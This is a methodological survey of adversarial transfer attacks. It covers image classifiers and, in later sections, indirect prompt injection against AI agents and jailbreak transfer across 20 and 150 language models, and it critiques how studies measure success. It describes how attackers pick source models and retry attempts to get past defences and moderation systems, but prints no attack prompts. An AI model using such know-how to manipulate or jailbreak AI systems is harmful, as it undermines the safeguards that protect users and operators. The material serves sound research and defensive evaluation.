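DI is an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image while building the perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the source, it fools the averaged model on 14.24% of images. Each image fools 7.01 models on average, or 39% of them, but only 0.68% of images, about 34 of the 5,000, fool every model. A reader could therefore come away with a different impression of the attack depending on which result is reported, even though all three come from the same images and targets.

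The 7.01 appears to include the source model, ResNet-50, because the success rates for the individual models add up to 7.08 with it and 6.08 without it. The typical image therefore fools about 6 of the 17 other models.

The measures also disagree about which attack is better.

| Attack (source ResNet-50) | Fools the averaged model | Models fooled, of 18 | Fools all 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
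| SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |

LinBP fools more models, but SGM does better on the other two measures, probably because it works better against transformers. To fool all 18 models, an image must fool the seven transformers, which resist both attacks most strongly. Transformers are also the largest group in the averaged model.

The appropriate measure depends on what the attacker wants to do. The number of models fooled suits an attacker who sends one image to many unrelated systems and benefits from each success. The averaged model represents a service that combines the predictions of several networks. The third measure suits an attacker who needs a single image to work everywhere, but it depends on the number of targets. Adding a target can lower it but never raise it, and it can't exceed the success rate on the most resistant target. Figures on this measure therefore aren't comparable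 between papers that use different numbers of targets.

By the third measure, 5.56% of the images that DI generated on the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled all 18 models, including the source, although the paper's abstract states that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models.

### How much a related model adds

The t-test on 17 targets treated each target as independent evidence. But three of the transformers are different sizes of one design (ViT), three more are versions of another (DeiT), and the four spiking networks were converted from just two CNNs. An attack that does unusually well on one of these models will probably do well on related ones too.

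Suppose that results on $k$ targets have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two of them have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent targets, $r$ is 0 and the variance is the usual $\sigma^2/k$. To find how many independent targets would give the same precision, set the expression equal to $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$ and solve:

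$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

In this formula, $r$ is the correlation between the results being averaged, such as LinBP's leads on different targets, not the rate at which examples transfer from one target to another. Its value depends on the population the targets are drawn from. Among all image classifiers, results on two CNNs are correlated because an attack that does better than average on one tends to do better than average on the other. Among CNNs alone, that shared advantage is already part of the average, so the correlation may largely disappear.

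In the comparison of LinBP and SGM, differences between the four types of target account for about 91% of the variation in the leads, so the correlation between targets of the same type is about 0.9. For a claim about image classifiers in general, the seven transformers provide about as much information as 1.1 independent models, and all 17 targets about as much as 3.7 if the four types are independent. Allowing for this correlation raises the standard error of LinBP's 2.9-point lead from 2.1 to about 5 points. The estimate is very rough with only four types, which aren't fully independent because the spiking and dynamic networks derive from CNNs. But it shows why the three CNNs that produced a p-value of 0.048 are closer to one observation than to three.

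Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, built PGD examples on each of 69 ImageNet classifiers, tested them on all the others, and grouped together models whose examples transferred well to one another. One of the ten groups contains 12 networks, most of them ResNets or close variants. The researchers chose the number ten beforehand, so it is not an estimate of how many distinct kinds exist. They also combined models to classify unattacked photographs. Five models from a single group reduced the average error by 12.6%, while four models from four different groups reduced it by 13.0%. This is a different task from transfer, but it shows the same effect, since the four less similar models did better than the five similar ones.

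### Architecture, training and the size of the perturbation

Experimenters usually vary their targets by varying the architecture. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues published evidence in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that varying the architecture is not enough. They studied defences that aim to classify an image correctly despite a perturbation. Some use adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples in the training data. Others use purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

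They first argue that the usual test, with a budget of 16, may damage an image so much that many models fail even if they share no particular weakness. They therefore repeated seven attacks with a budget of 4, and also in targeted form. They kept only photographs that every model in a comparison classified correctly before the attack. The source was an ordinary ResNet-50, the targets were three other ordinary classifiers, and each figure below is the average over those three.

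| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

With the smaller budget, the best attack's success rate on the target models falls from 71.9% to 14.3%, although every attack still fools the source on at least 94% of images. OPS stays first and PGD last, but BFA drops from second to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second. BFA and MEF differ by only about 2 points in each column, which is too little to establish a reversal with 500 images and three targets.

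The drop shows that a transfer rate applies to a particular budget and goal, but it does not prove that generic damage caused most of the earlier successes. PGD used the same budget of 16 and fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so a perturbation of that size is not enough on its own to fool them. The other attacks might produce more damaging patterns within the same limit or be better at finding shared weaknesses. Random noise of the same size, which Szegedy and colleagues used as a comparison, would test only whether size alone is enough. The targeted attacks failed on the targets partly because they were weak. Even on its source model, AWT reached the chosen label on only 13.6% of images, and BFA did so on 27.0%.

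The test of architecture used two copies of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. With a budget of 4, examples built on the ordinary copy fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% to 2.2% of images, depending on the attack. Examples built on the adversarially trained copy fooled the ordinary one on 1.4% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained copy's resistance was partly expected, since even a direct PGD attack on it succeeded on only 32.2% of images. But shared training mattered more in this case than shared architecture. PGD examples built on three adversarially trained models of other architectures fooled the same copy on 6.8% to 7.4% of images, compared with 0.4% for those built on the ordinary ResNet-50.

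This result comes from one architecture, with one copy trained each way. It shows that sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer, but not that architecture is unimportant. Among models without adversarial training, Hwang and colleagues found that architecture mattered more than training technique. Converting their similarity scores back into success rates gives an average of roughly 15% for transfer between different architectures, and about 26% for transfer between ResNet-50s trained with different techniques. Architecture is therefore a reasonable guide to which ordinary models are related, but adversarial training can outweigh it. An experimenter who wants varied targets has to vary both, because six adversarially trained networks with six architectures may still belong to one family.

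### 3,500 results from seven models

A large number of results can make a narrow choice of targets hard to notice. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) studied four CNNs and three transformers on four collections of medical images, using seven attacks and five budgets. They report 3,500 configurations, but tested each source only on targets of its own family. The CNNs form 16 source-target pairs and the transformers form 9, so the total is 25 pairs × 7 attacks × 5 budgets × 4 collections = 3,500.

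Seven of the 25 combinations are attacks on the source model itself, which leaves 18 transfer pairs. The study omits the 24 pairs that would cross from a CNN to a transformer or back, so it provides no evidence about transfer between the two families, even though its introduction presents cross-architecture transfer as a central uncertainty.

Even within one family, seven models support only limited conclusions. Curl and colleagues tested three vision transformers and found average success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for attacks between them. They conclude that access to any one vision transformer would let an attacker fool others more than 91% of the time. On ordinary photographs, however, Yu and colleagues found that PGD examples built on ViT-B/16 with a budget of 16 fooled DeiT-B on 29.5% of images and Swin-B on 14.0%.

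The difference may come from the medical images, but a simpler possible explanation is that many of the recorded successes are errors the networks would have made without an attack. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and received no further training on medical images, and the paper describes no step that removes images they already misclassified. Such errors would explain why the success rate between CNNs stays between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grows from 2 to 32, and why six quite different attacks all have average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%.

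The seventh attack reached 92.3%, which Curl and colleagues present as evidence that combining several sources improves transfer. But as they describe it, the attack combines all the source models in a family, and every target in the family is also a source. The attack would then have had access to the models it was tested on, so this result is not evidence about held-out targets.

### When one family is enough

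An attacker may care about only one model family. For example, someone who knows that a service uses a vision transformer doesn't need an attack that works on spiking networks. This is a good reason to test a narrow group of targets, which also gives the comparison more power.

Across all 17 targets, it was unclear whether LinBP or SGM was the better attack. On the seven transformers, however, SGM wins every time, by an average of 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the seven are a fair sample of transformers, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 3.1 to 6.6 points, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.016. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the three ViTs and three DeiTs resemble one another. The result applies only to examples built on one copy of ResNet-50.

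Rank reversals also matter less to an attacker who knows the target's family, because they could use SGM against transformers and LinBP against CNNs. If they can send two images, one made with each attack, they may not need to know the family. The overall ranking matters when they have to commit to one attack before knowing the target.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe a realistic attacker who needs only one family. A company may keep its defence private while using a method whose code is public, and an attacker can build examples against the public version. In their experiments, examples built with one public purifier and a budget of 4 succeeded against eight other purifiers on 58% to 96% of images. Without an attack, systems with those purifiers misclassified 2% to 13%. All eight passed their output to the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker also used, so the experiment covers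 only an attacker with the wrong purifier but the right classifier. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

The reply depends on knowing the family and defining it correctly. An attacker who knew only the architecture would put the two ResNet-50s in one family, but almost no examples transferred from the ordinary copy to the adversarially trained one. An attacker who does not even know the architecture needs to know how the attack performs across families. So does a company choosing between a CNN and a transformer, because a test within either family does not measure whether examples transfer from one to the other.

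## Choosing source models, and why pairs are not independent observations

An experimenter can test an attack on a wide range of targets and still build every adversarial example on one source model, as Wang and colleagues do by default in their 2026 benchmark. A high success rate may then be due to the attack or to the choice of source model.

Running two attacks on the same source model removes part of the problem, because a good source helps both. But one attack's advantage over the other can also depend on the source, as TI's advantage over PGD on transformer targets did in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

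### Good sources and easy targets

The success rate from source $s$ to target $t$ can be split into four parts:

$$R_{st} = \mu + a_s + b_t + c_{st}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $b_t$ is how easily the target is fooled, and $c_{st}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. The difference between the two directions for models A and B is then

$$R_{AB} - R_{BA} = (a_A - a_B) + (b_B - b_A) + (c_{AB} - c_{BA})$$

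Transfer from A to B can therefore exceed transfer from B to A because A is the better source, because B is the easier target, or because of something specific to the two models. The asymmetry that Liu and colleagues found between GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 fits any of these explanations. Distinguishing between the explanations requires results for both models paired with other models.

Sources should be compared on targets they have in common, because averaging each row of a matrix can give the wrong answer about which source is best. In the invented matrix from the first section, the off-diagonal averages are 27.5% for source A, 25% for B and 30% for C, so C looks best. Yet on target B, source A succeeds on 40% of images and C on 35%, and on target A, source B succeeds on 30% and C on 25%. C has the highest average only because it is also the hardest target, and its own average excludes that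 target.

### Forty-eight models in both roles

The largest test of source effects on images comes from Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*. They used 48 ImageNet classifiers as both sources and targets, giving 2,304 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They ran three transfer attacks on 100 images that all 48 models classified correctly.

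They did not score the attacks by transfer success rate. They argued that a robust source can need such a large perturbation that the result fools any weaker model, which says little about whether the source was a good choice. For each image, they took the direction of change that the attack had found on the source and scaled it until the target changed its label. The size of the change at that point is the distortion, roughly the average change per pixel value. They compared it with two reference points: a white-box attack on the target itself, and a black-box attack that sees only the target's labels and may send it up to 2,000 queries. If $D$ is the average distortion an attack needs, their score is equivalent to

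$$T_{st} = \frac{D_{\text{black-box}} - D_{st}}{D_{\text{black-box}} - D_{\text{white-box}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the transfer attack did as well as the white-box attack, which has full access to the target, and 0 means that it did only as well as the black-box attack. If the white-box attack needed an average distortion of 1 and the black-box attack needed 11, a source whose transfer attack needed 6 would score 0.5, and one whose attack needed 16 would score −0.5.

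The table gives the average scores when the attacker uses one source per example and has no source with the target's architecture. DI is the resizing and padding attack mentioned earlier, and TAIG and DWP are the other two transfer attacks.

| How the attacker picks the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| By querying the target | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
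| By testing on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| By both methods | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best source, known in hindsight | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The choice of source model can affect the score more than the choice of attack. DI scores −0.16 with random sources and 0.52 with its best ones, a difference of 0.68. PGD, which was not designed to transfer, scores 0.29 with its best sources. DI therefore leads when each attack has its best sources, but a comparison that used a good source for PGD and an average one for DI could reverse the order.

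The negative averages are hard to interpret because the score has no lower limit, so a few images that need enormous changes can pull the average down. For one photograph, Maho and colleagues report a distortion of 5.6 with the best source, 35.9 with a random one and 87.8 with the worst. The average could therefore be −0.16 even if the transfer attack did better than the black-box attack on a typical image. Their results for one target, a small CoaT-Lite model, are easier to interpret. An attacker who picked the source at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

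Some models were good or bad sources almost regardless of the target. Adversarial examples made on one version of the PiT transformer transferred well to every target, while the convolutional network DPN68b was always a poor source. Transfer was usually better between similar architectures, but examples made on ConViT transferred exceptionally well to Twins, which has a very different architecture.

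### Picking the source after seeing the target

The selection methods in the table differ in whether they query the target. An attacker who queries it sends 200 ordinary photographs and picks the source whose outputs are most similar to the target's. An attacker can also choose without querying, by building an example on each source, testing it on the other models in their collection, and keeping the source whose example works best on them. Querying alone raises DI's score from −0.16 to 0.18, but adding queries to the tests on other models raises it only from 0.38 to 0.40.

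A paper can fairly report 0.40 if it describes the selection as part of the attack and counts the queries. The 0.52 is different because no attacker could know in advance which source would do best. An experimenter who tries several sources, looks at the results on the target and reports only the best one is giving a figure like the 0.52, even if the paper calls the attack query-free.

Reporting the best result also inflates the success rate through chance alone. Suppose ten sources all have a true success rate of 40% on some target, and the experimenter measures each on 100 images. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 47.5%. With 1,000 images per source, it will average about 42.4%. The experimenter can remove this bias by choosing the source on one set of images and measuring its rate on another. But if the sources really do differ, the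 new rate is still that of an attacker who could test sources on the target before choosing one. The average or range over all the sources is more relevant to an attacker who couldn't.

Choosing a source separately for each image raises the measured success rate even further. Maho and colleagues found that even the best source for a target was best on only about 60% of the images, so an attacker who could switch sources after seeing the results would gain on many of the others. The measured rate would then combine the successes of many sources and be higher than any single source could achieve.

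An ensemble attack, which builds on several source models at once, depends less on any one of them. DI scored 0.43 with three random sources, slightly better than with a single source chosen by the best practical method, and 0.64 with three well-chosen sources. In one example, the choice of sources mattered more than their number, as three selected sources scored 0.56 against a target and 20 random ones scored 0.47.

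Some ensemble attacks adapt to the target while they run. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes one that reweights its source models based on the target's responses. The paper reports successful targeted attacks with 20 sources and an average of three queries. The attacker uses those queries to fit the sources to the target, so the result does not measure transfer to an unseen model.

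In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested whether such feedback was responsible for the success of ensemble attacks. They evaluated 15 attacks on 11 target models, in 17 settings according to their abstract, using ImageNet and the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Some settings used sources from the target's family, some used sources from other families, and some used a target that had been made robust. They concluded that earlier evaluations were "systematically biased" because they covered only overly optimistic settings. Of the eight earlier ensemble attacks they list, six used three or four sources, one used 10 and one used 20.

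Success depended mostly on the source models. It was high when they resembled the target and fell sharply when they came from other families. In 2024, *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* had reported a significant drop in success when ensembles of CNNs were used to attack transformers. With mismatched sources, the published methods did worse than a baseline that weights every source equally and uses queries only to check whether the current example works. Brau and colleagues found that using the query results to adjust the weights never improved on this baseline. Each check gives the attacker another attempt, so some of the success that earlier papers credited to clever use of feedback may have come from having several tries.

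These findings are compatible with those on the 48 models. In that study, querying the target helped when the attacker would otherwise have chosen at random from about 45 candidates, but hardly at all once the candidates had been tested on one another. TransferBench starts from a fixed set of sources and tests whether queries improve the weights given to them. In both studies, the sources available to the attacker mattered more than the target's feedback.

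### Commercial services and the missing best architecture

Attackers of a commercial service cannot look up which source model resembles it. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested image services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba using 180 combinations of source model and attack. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, they built 36,000 adversarial examples from 200 images. They found no source architecture that dominated on the commercial services, although an earlier laboratory study had found that examples built on VGG networks transferred well to every target.

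That conclusion is based on three architectures, Inception, VGG and ResNet, which is a small number for ruling out a dominant one. The results were also averaged over the services, which could hide an architecture that does best on one service and worst on another.

Their own results on VGG show how much the choice of a representative matters. They compared VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers on the object task. Examples built on VGG-16 made the services fail about 8 percentage points more often than examples built on VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. VGG-16 also represented VGG in the comparison of architectures, so VGG would probably have looked worse there with any of the other three.

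Mao and colleagues take the result as evidence that a source of moderate depth is better than a shallower or deeper one. The p-value is below 0.001, but it comes from a regression that counts each combination of attack, service and network as a separate observation. Nine attacks and four services give 36 results for VGG-16, and as the paper describes the experiment, all 36 used the same trained copy. The results are good evidence that this copy was a better source than the other three networks, but they don't show whether the reason was its 16 layers or chance variation in its training.

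A second regression, on ResNet sources, seems to contradict the finding that sources matter so much, because the source's training and depth explained only about 1% of the variation in the misclassification rate. Differences between the services explained 64.5%. Adding the source's pretraining and training data raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. Adding the source's depth made no visible difference.

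The difference probably comes from which sources each study included. The 18 sources in this regression were ResNets of three depths, all trained or fine-tuned on the same ten classes of photographs, while the 48 models covered about 15 architectures. When sources are very similar, the choice of source can have little effect, and the same is true of targets. The two studies also used different measures of success. The 1% applies only to variations on ResNet, and an experiment meant to measure how much sources matter has to include dissimilar ones.

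Attacks from more accurate sources did not always transfer better either. Pretraining made the sources about 5% more accurate but lowered their untargeted success against the services by 1.8 percentage points.

### Attacks that had already succeeded

Experiments on language models involve a further kind of selection, because experimenters often start with a collection of attacks that worked on some model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced such a collection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on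 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For a benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. Rerunning such a set on other models gives a conditional transfer rate, because every attack in it has already succeeded at least once against its source model. This rate does not measure how often a new attack by the same participant would work, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the number of attempts.

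An attack that gets past the most resistant source model is also likely to be stronger than one that gets past the weakest. If attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded widely on other models, the reason might be their strength rather than any similarity between that model and the others. A comparison of rows would then combine the effects of the source's properties and the effort participants needed to break it.

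Resistant models also contribute few attacks. With 50 attacks and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±14 points, even if the attacks are independent. They may not be, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one participant's attacks can be variations on a single idea. The number of distinct ideas may be a better guide to the sample size than the number of attacks.

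It is not always clear which model is the source. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate transfer. An attack recorded as a success against one model may have been developed against three. The equivalent in an image experiment would be using some of the target models to build the input.

Testing a model on attacks that had already broken it also distorts comparisons between models. A model broken nine times in every scenario would contribute 369 of the 2,679 attacks, or about 14%. Suppose it fails on 80% of those attacks and on 20% of the rest. Its failure rate over the whole set would be 28%, while a model with the same two rates that contributed only 40 attacks would score 21%. The seven-point gap would come from the number of attacks each model contributed, not from transfer. Removing each model's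 own attacks from its test set gives 20% for both.

Selection can also lower the measured transfer rate. The competition's organisers published 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model, chosen because they had not transferred to any closed-source model. This choice makes publication safer, but a researcher who used the 95 attacks to estimate transfer from Qwen to those models would find almost none.

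### Similarity as a predictor

If success depends so much on the source, researchers need a way to predict which source suits which target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for predictors among 20 open-weight language models (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to prevent. They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A separate language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

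A jailbreak's strength on the source was its average score over the ten responses. It succeeded on the target if the highest of the ten scores there reached 0.5. The models' similarity was measured by how often the same prompts were close together in both models' internal representations, using 10,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful requests.

They then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Strength on the source predicted success well for every highly similar pair, but among dissimilar pairs it predicted well for some and poorly for others.

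All 20 models received the same fixed prompts, so none was a source in the sense of having a jailbreak built against it. The experiment tests whether two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions of each pair because their similarity measure is symmetric. This is reasonable for their question, but it hides any asymmetry in transfer and leaves 190 distinct values for the 380 pairs they plot.

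They report a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters and conclude that the relationship strengthens with scale. Only six of their models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The six models form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family. The tighter fit could reflect scale or the particular selection of these six models.

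A second experiment gives more direct evidence that similarity matters. For three source-target pairs from different families, Angell and colleagues trained the source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless instructions. Similarity and transfer increased in all three pairs. Between a Gemma and a Qwen model, for example, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Changing the source while keeping the target fixed rules out many alternative explanations. But three increases out of three give a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.25, so expecting the same result in other pairs depends partly on accepting the proposed mechanism.

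One of their two transfer measures averages success on the target over the published jailbreaks that are strong on the source, so training the source can also change which prompts are averaged. Training does not alter the prompts or the target's responses to them, so any rise in the average must come from that change in the set. The trained source may have become a better guide to the target, but it may also have become harder to jailbreak, leaving only prompts that work on most models. Their other test partly avoids this ambiguity because it uses new attacks built on the source before and after training. The attacks built after training transferred better.

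### How many observations a matrix contains

A large matrix of source and target models produces an impressive number of observations, but many of them share models. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, a 2023 study of transfer by Alecci, Conti and colleagues, has 24 models for each task and 1,728 observations per attack. The 24 models form 24 × 24 = 576 pairs, and 1,728 is three times that. All pairs in a row of the matrix share a source, and all pairs in a column share a target. Excluding models paired with themselves, at most 12 pairs can be chosen without using a model twice.

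The 48-model matrix shows how shared models create dependence between pairs. DPN68b was a poor source for every target, so it added 47 low scores that largely measure the same fact. All 47 would be missing if the experimenters had happened not to download DPN68b.

The variance formula from the second section gives a sense of the cost. Take its invented components, 100 for sources, 400 for targets and 100 for pairs, and ignore the uncertainty from inputs. With 24 sources and 24 targets, the variance of the average success rate is

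$$\frac{100}{24} + \frac{400}{24} + \frac{100}{576} \approx 21$$

The standard error is therefore about 4.6 points. An experimenter who treated the 576 pairs as independent would divide the total variance of 600 by 576, take the square root, and get a standard error of about 1 point. In this example, the 576 pairs provide as much information about the average as 29 independent ones.

The formula assumes the sources and targets are separate samples. When the same 24 models serve as both, the variance also depends on whether good sources tend to be easy targets. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error in the example to about 5.4 points, while a negative correlation would lower it.

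Dependence affects correlations as well as averages. Each of the 20 language models appears in 19 of the 190 distinct pairs. If one model represented prompts differently from all the others and also failed on different jailbreaks, it would add 19 points with low similarity and poor prediction. Those points could make a relationship look well supported even though they all came from one unusual model. An analysis can allow for this by treating the models, rather than the pairs, as the units that vary.

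Adding models helps, but by less than the increase in pairs would suggest. Going from 24 models to 48 quadruples the pairs, which would halve the standard error if the pairs were independent. In the example with separate samples, the standard error falls only from 4.6 points to 3.2.

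## Training seeds: how far one trained copy stands for its recipe

Mao and colleagues had only one trained copy of VGG-16, and a copy trained from a different seed might have been no better as a source than their other VGG networks. A training recipe is everything the developer chooses, such as the architecture, the data and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The seed usually determines the rest, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples.

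An attack can have the same average success rate on two copies of a classifier trained from different seeds, even if different images fool each copy. Suppose the experimenter with classifiers A, B and C trains a second copy of B from a new seed and tests it on the same 1,000 images built against A. Each copy of B misclassifies 400 of them. The two sets of 400 could be identical, or they could have no image in common. If the two copies' errors were independent, about 160 images would fool both.

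### The average over ten copies

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured how much the average changes. They trained ten copies of each of three image classifiers, changing only the seed, and used every copy as a source against the other nine, which gives 90 source-target pairs per recipe. They report the conditional success rate, on images that both the source and the target classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 90 pairs for PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. SGD and Adam are two common optimisers.

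| Architecture | Trained with SGD | Trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9% ± 1.1 | 98.2% ± 0.3 |
| VGG11 | 58.6% ± 1.7 | 51.8% ± 4.3 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 83.0% ± 1.1 | 49.1% ± 2.3 |

For the ResNet18 copies trained with SGD, about 9,000 images fooled each source, so sampling images would add only about 0.3 points to the standard deviation. Most of the 1.1-point standard deviation therefore reflects real differences between copies. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the optimiser, which lowered the rate for the normalised VGG11 by 34 points. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters and that initialisation does not play a significant role.

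Their conclusion fits most of the table, but VGG11 trained with Adam is an exception. The difference in success rate between two pairs of copies from that recipe, with no model in common, would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The number of images on which the attack fooled the source models also varied, with a mean of 3,288 and a standard deviation of 593. The seed can therefore matter more for one recipe than for another. The table gives only the number of images that transferred, so we can't tell from it whether they were the same images.

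### Two sources and one hundred targets

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, looked at individual inputs. They trained 102 copies of the convolutional network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, differing only in their initial weights, and used two as sources and 100 as targets. On each source, they built 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 photographs. They matched each version with the one built on the other source using identical attack settings, which gave 10,000 pairs.

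Katzir and Elovici then tested both versions in each pair on the 100 targets, counting a match when both fooled the target or both failed. The versions matched 82% of the time for targeted attacks and 80% for untargeted ones. When they excluded pairs in which neither version fooled any target, the match rates fell to 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

The higher figures are flattering because most of the matches were shared failures. If $z$ is the share of pairs that they removed, the untargeted figures satisfy

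$$z \times 100\% + (1 - z) \times 27\% = 80\%$$

which gives a $z$ of about 73%. For targeted attacks, it is about 79%. An attack so weak that it never transferred would score 100% on this measure, whatever the seeds did.

The lower figures also need careful interpretation, because the filter discards shared failures even though two sources agree about an input when both show it to be useless. The remaining pairs match less than half the time, so less often than two fair coin tosses would. If Katzir and Elovici counted each target separately, as their description suggests, then typically one version fooled many targets and its counterpart fooled few.

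A more useful measure is how often a target fooled by one version was also fooled by its counterpart, and the published figures give an upper limit. For untargeted attacks, 20% of all results were mismatches, and at most 27% of 27%, or 7.4%, were shared successes. If the two sources were equally strong, the mismatches split evenly, so the rate is at most 7.4/(7.4 + 10), or about 43%. For targeted attacks, it is at most about 25%. A new seed for the source therefore changed many individual results even though the architecture, data and attack settings stayed the same.

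These figures compare two different images, one built on each source. They don't show whether a single image fools different copies of the target. Another of Katzir and Elovici's experiments addresses this, using one VGG-19 source, 100 copies of the target and 10,000 adversarial images. For each image, they calculated the share of copies it fooled. For untargeted attacks, these shares averaged 0.36, and their standard deviation appears to be 0.45. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.48, which would require every image to fool either all of the copies or none. If the published figures are right, well over half of the images fooled either fewer than 10 of the 100 copies or more than 90.

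The seed therefore seems to have mattered much more in the source than in the target. Building the attack on a different source copy often changed whether it transferred, but most of the target copies responded to a given image in the same way.

### Whether unpredictable transfer is still a threat

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real-world systems. Their argument has three steps:

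1. Many attackers cannot afford a failed attempt, so they need to know beforehand that a particular input will work.
2. Without the target's parameters, they cannot predict this.
3. They will therefore choose another method.

One example is a traveller who wants to get past an airport's face recognition system. An 80% chance of success is not enough, because it leaves a 20% chance of detection.

The argument is reasonable for this traveller, but many attackers lose little by failing. Someone uploading banned pictures to a moderation service may lose nothing when the service blocks one. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the average untargeted rate of 36% gives an 89% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 99% chance in ten. For targeted attacks, at 23%, the chances are 73% and 93%. Even at the 8% that Katzir and Elovici measured on handwritten digits, ten attempts give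 a 57% chance of at least one success.

Attempts are plausibly independent only if the attacker uses different photographs, because adversarial versions of the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. On the digits, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among versions of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all images. An attacker who must alter one specific photograph therefore gains much less from repeated attempts.

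The second step of the argument is also questionable. The attacker could train several copies of the target's recipe, test each image on them, and send only the images that fool nearly all of them. If the standard deviation of 0.45 is correct, this would often predict the result on one more copy, but the attacker would have to know the recipe. When Katzir and Elovici tested examples built on a convolutional network against random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), the average success rate rose from 8% to 74%. An example's success on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success on the convolutional networks, so tests on copies of the wrong recipe would have predicted the result poorly.

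The choice of attack may also explain some of the unpredictability, because images that barely fool one copy can understate how much the copies have in common. Katzir and Elovici used a method that moves along the source's decision boundary, where the label changes, so their images ended up only just across it. Ravikumar and colleagues tested a similar case with the CW attack on copies of ResNet18. When CW stopped as soon as the source changed its label, 3.9% of the images transferred to another copy, compared with 82.9% when CW had to make the source confidently wrong, although the changes to the images were then more than five times as large.

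### 150 language models and the same jailbreaks

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would fail on the same jailbreaks if its developer retrained it from scratch. Their paper, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, is the largest study of seeds in language models and measures both average results and results on individual inputs.

Developers first pretrain such a model to predict text from a very large collection, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues started from 75 published models with 1 billion parameters each, covering 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text) with 3 pretraining seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training twice, using 2 post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. The pretraining seed sets the initial parameters and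 the order of the data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

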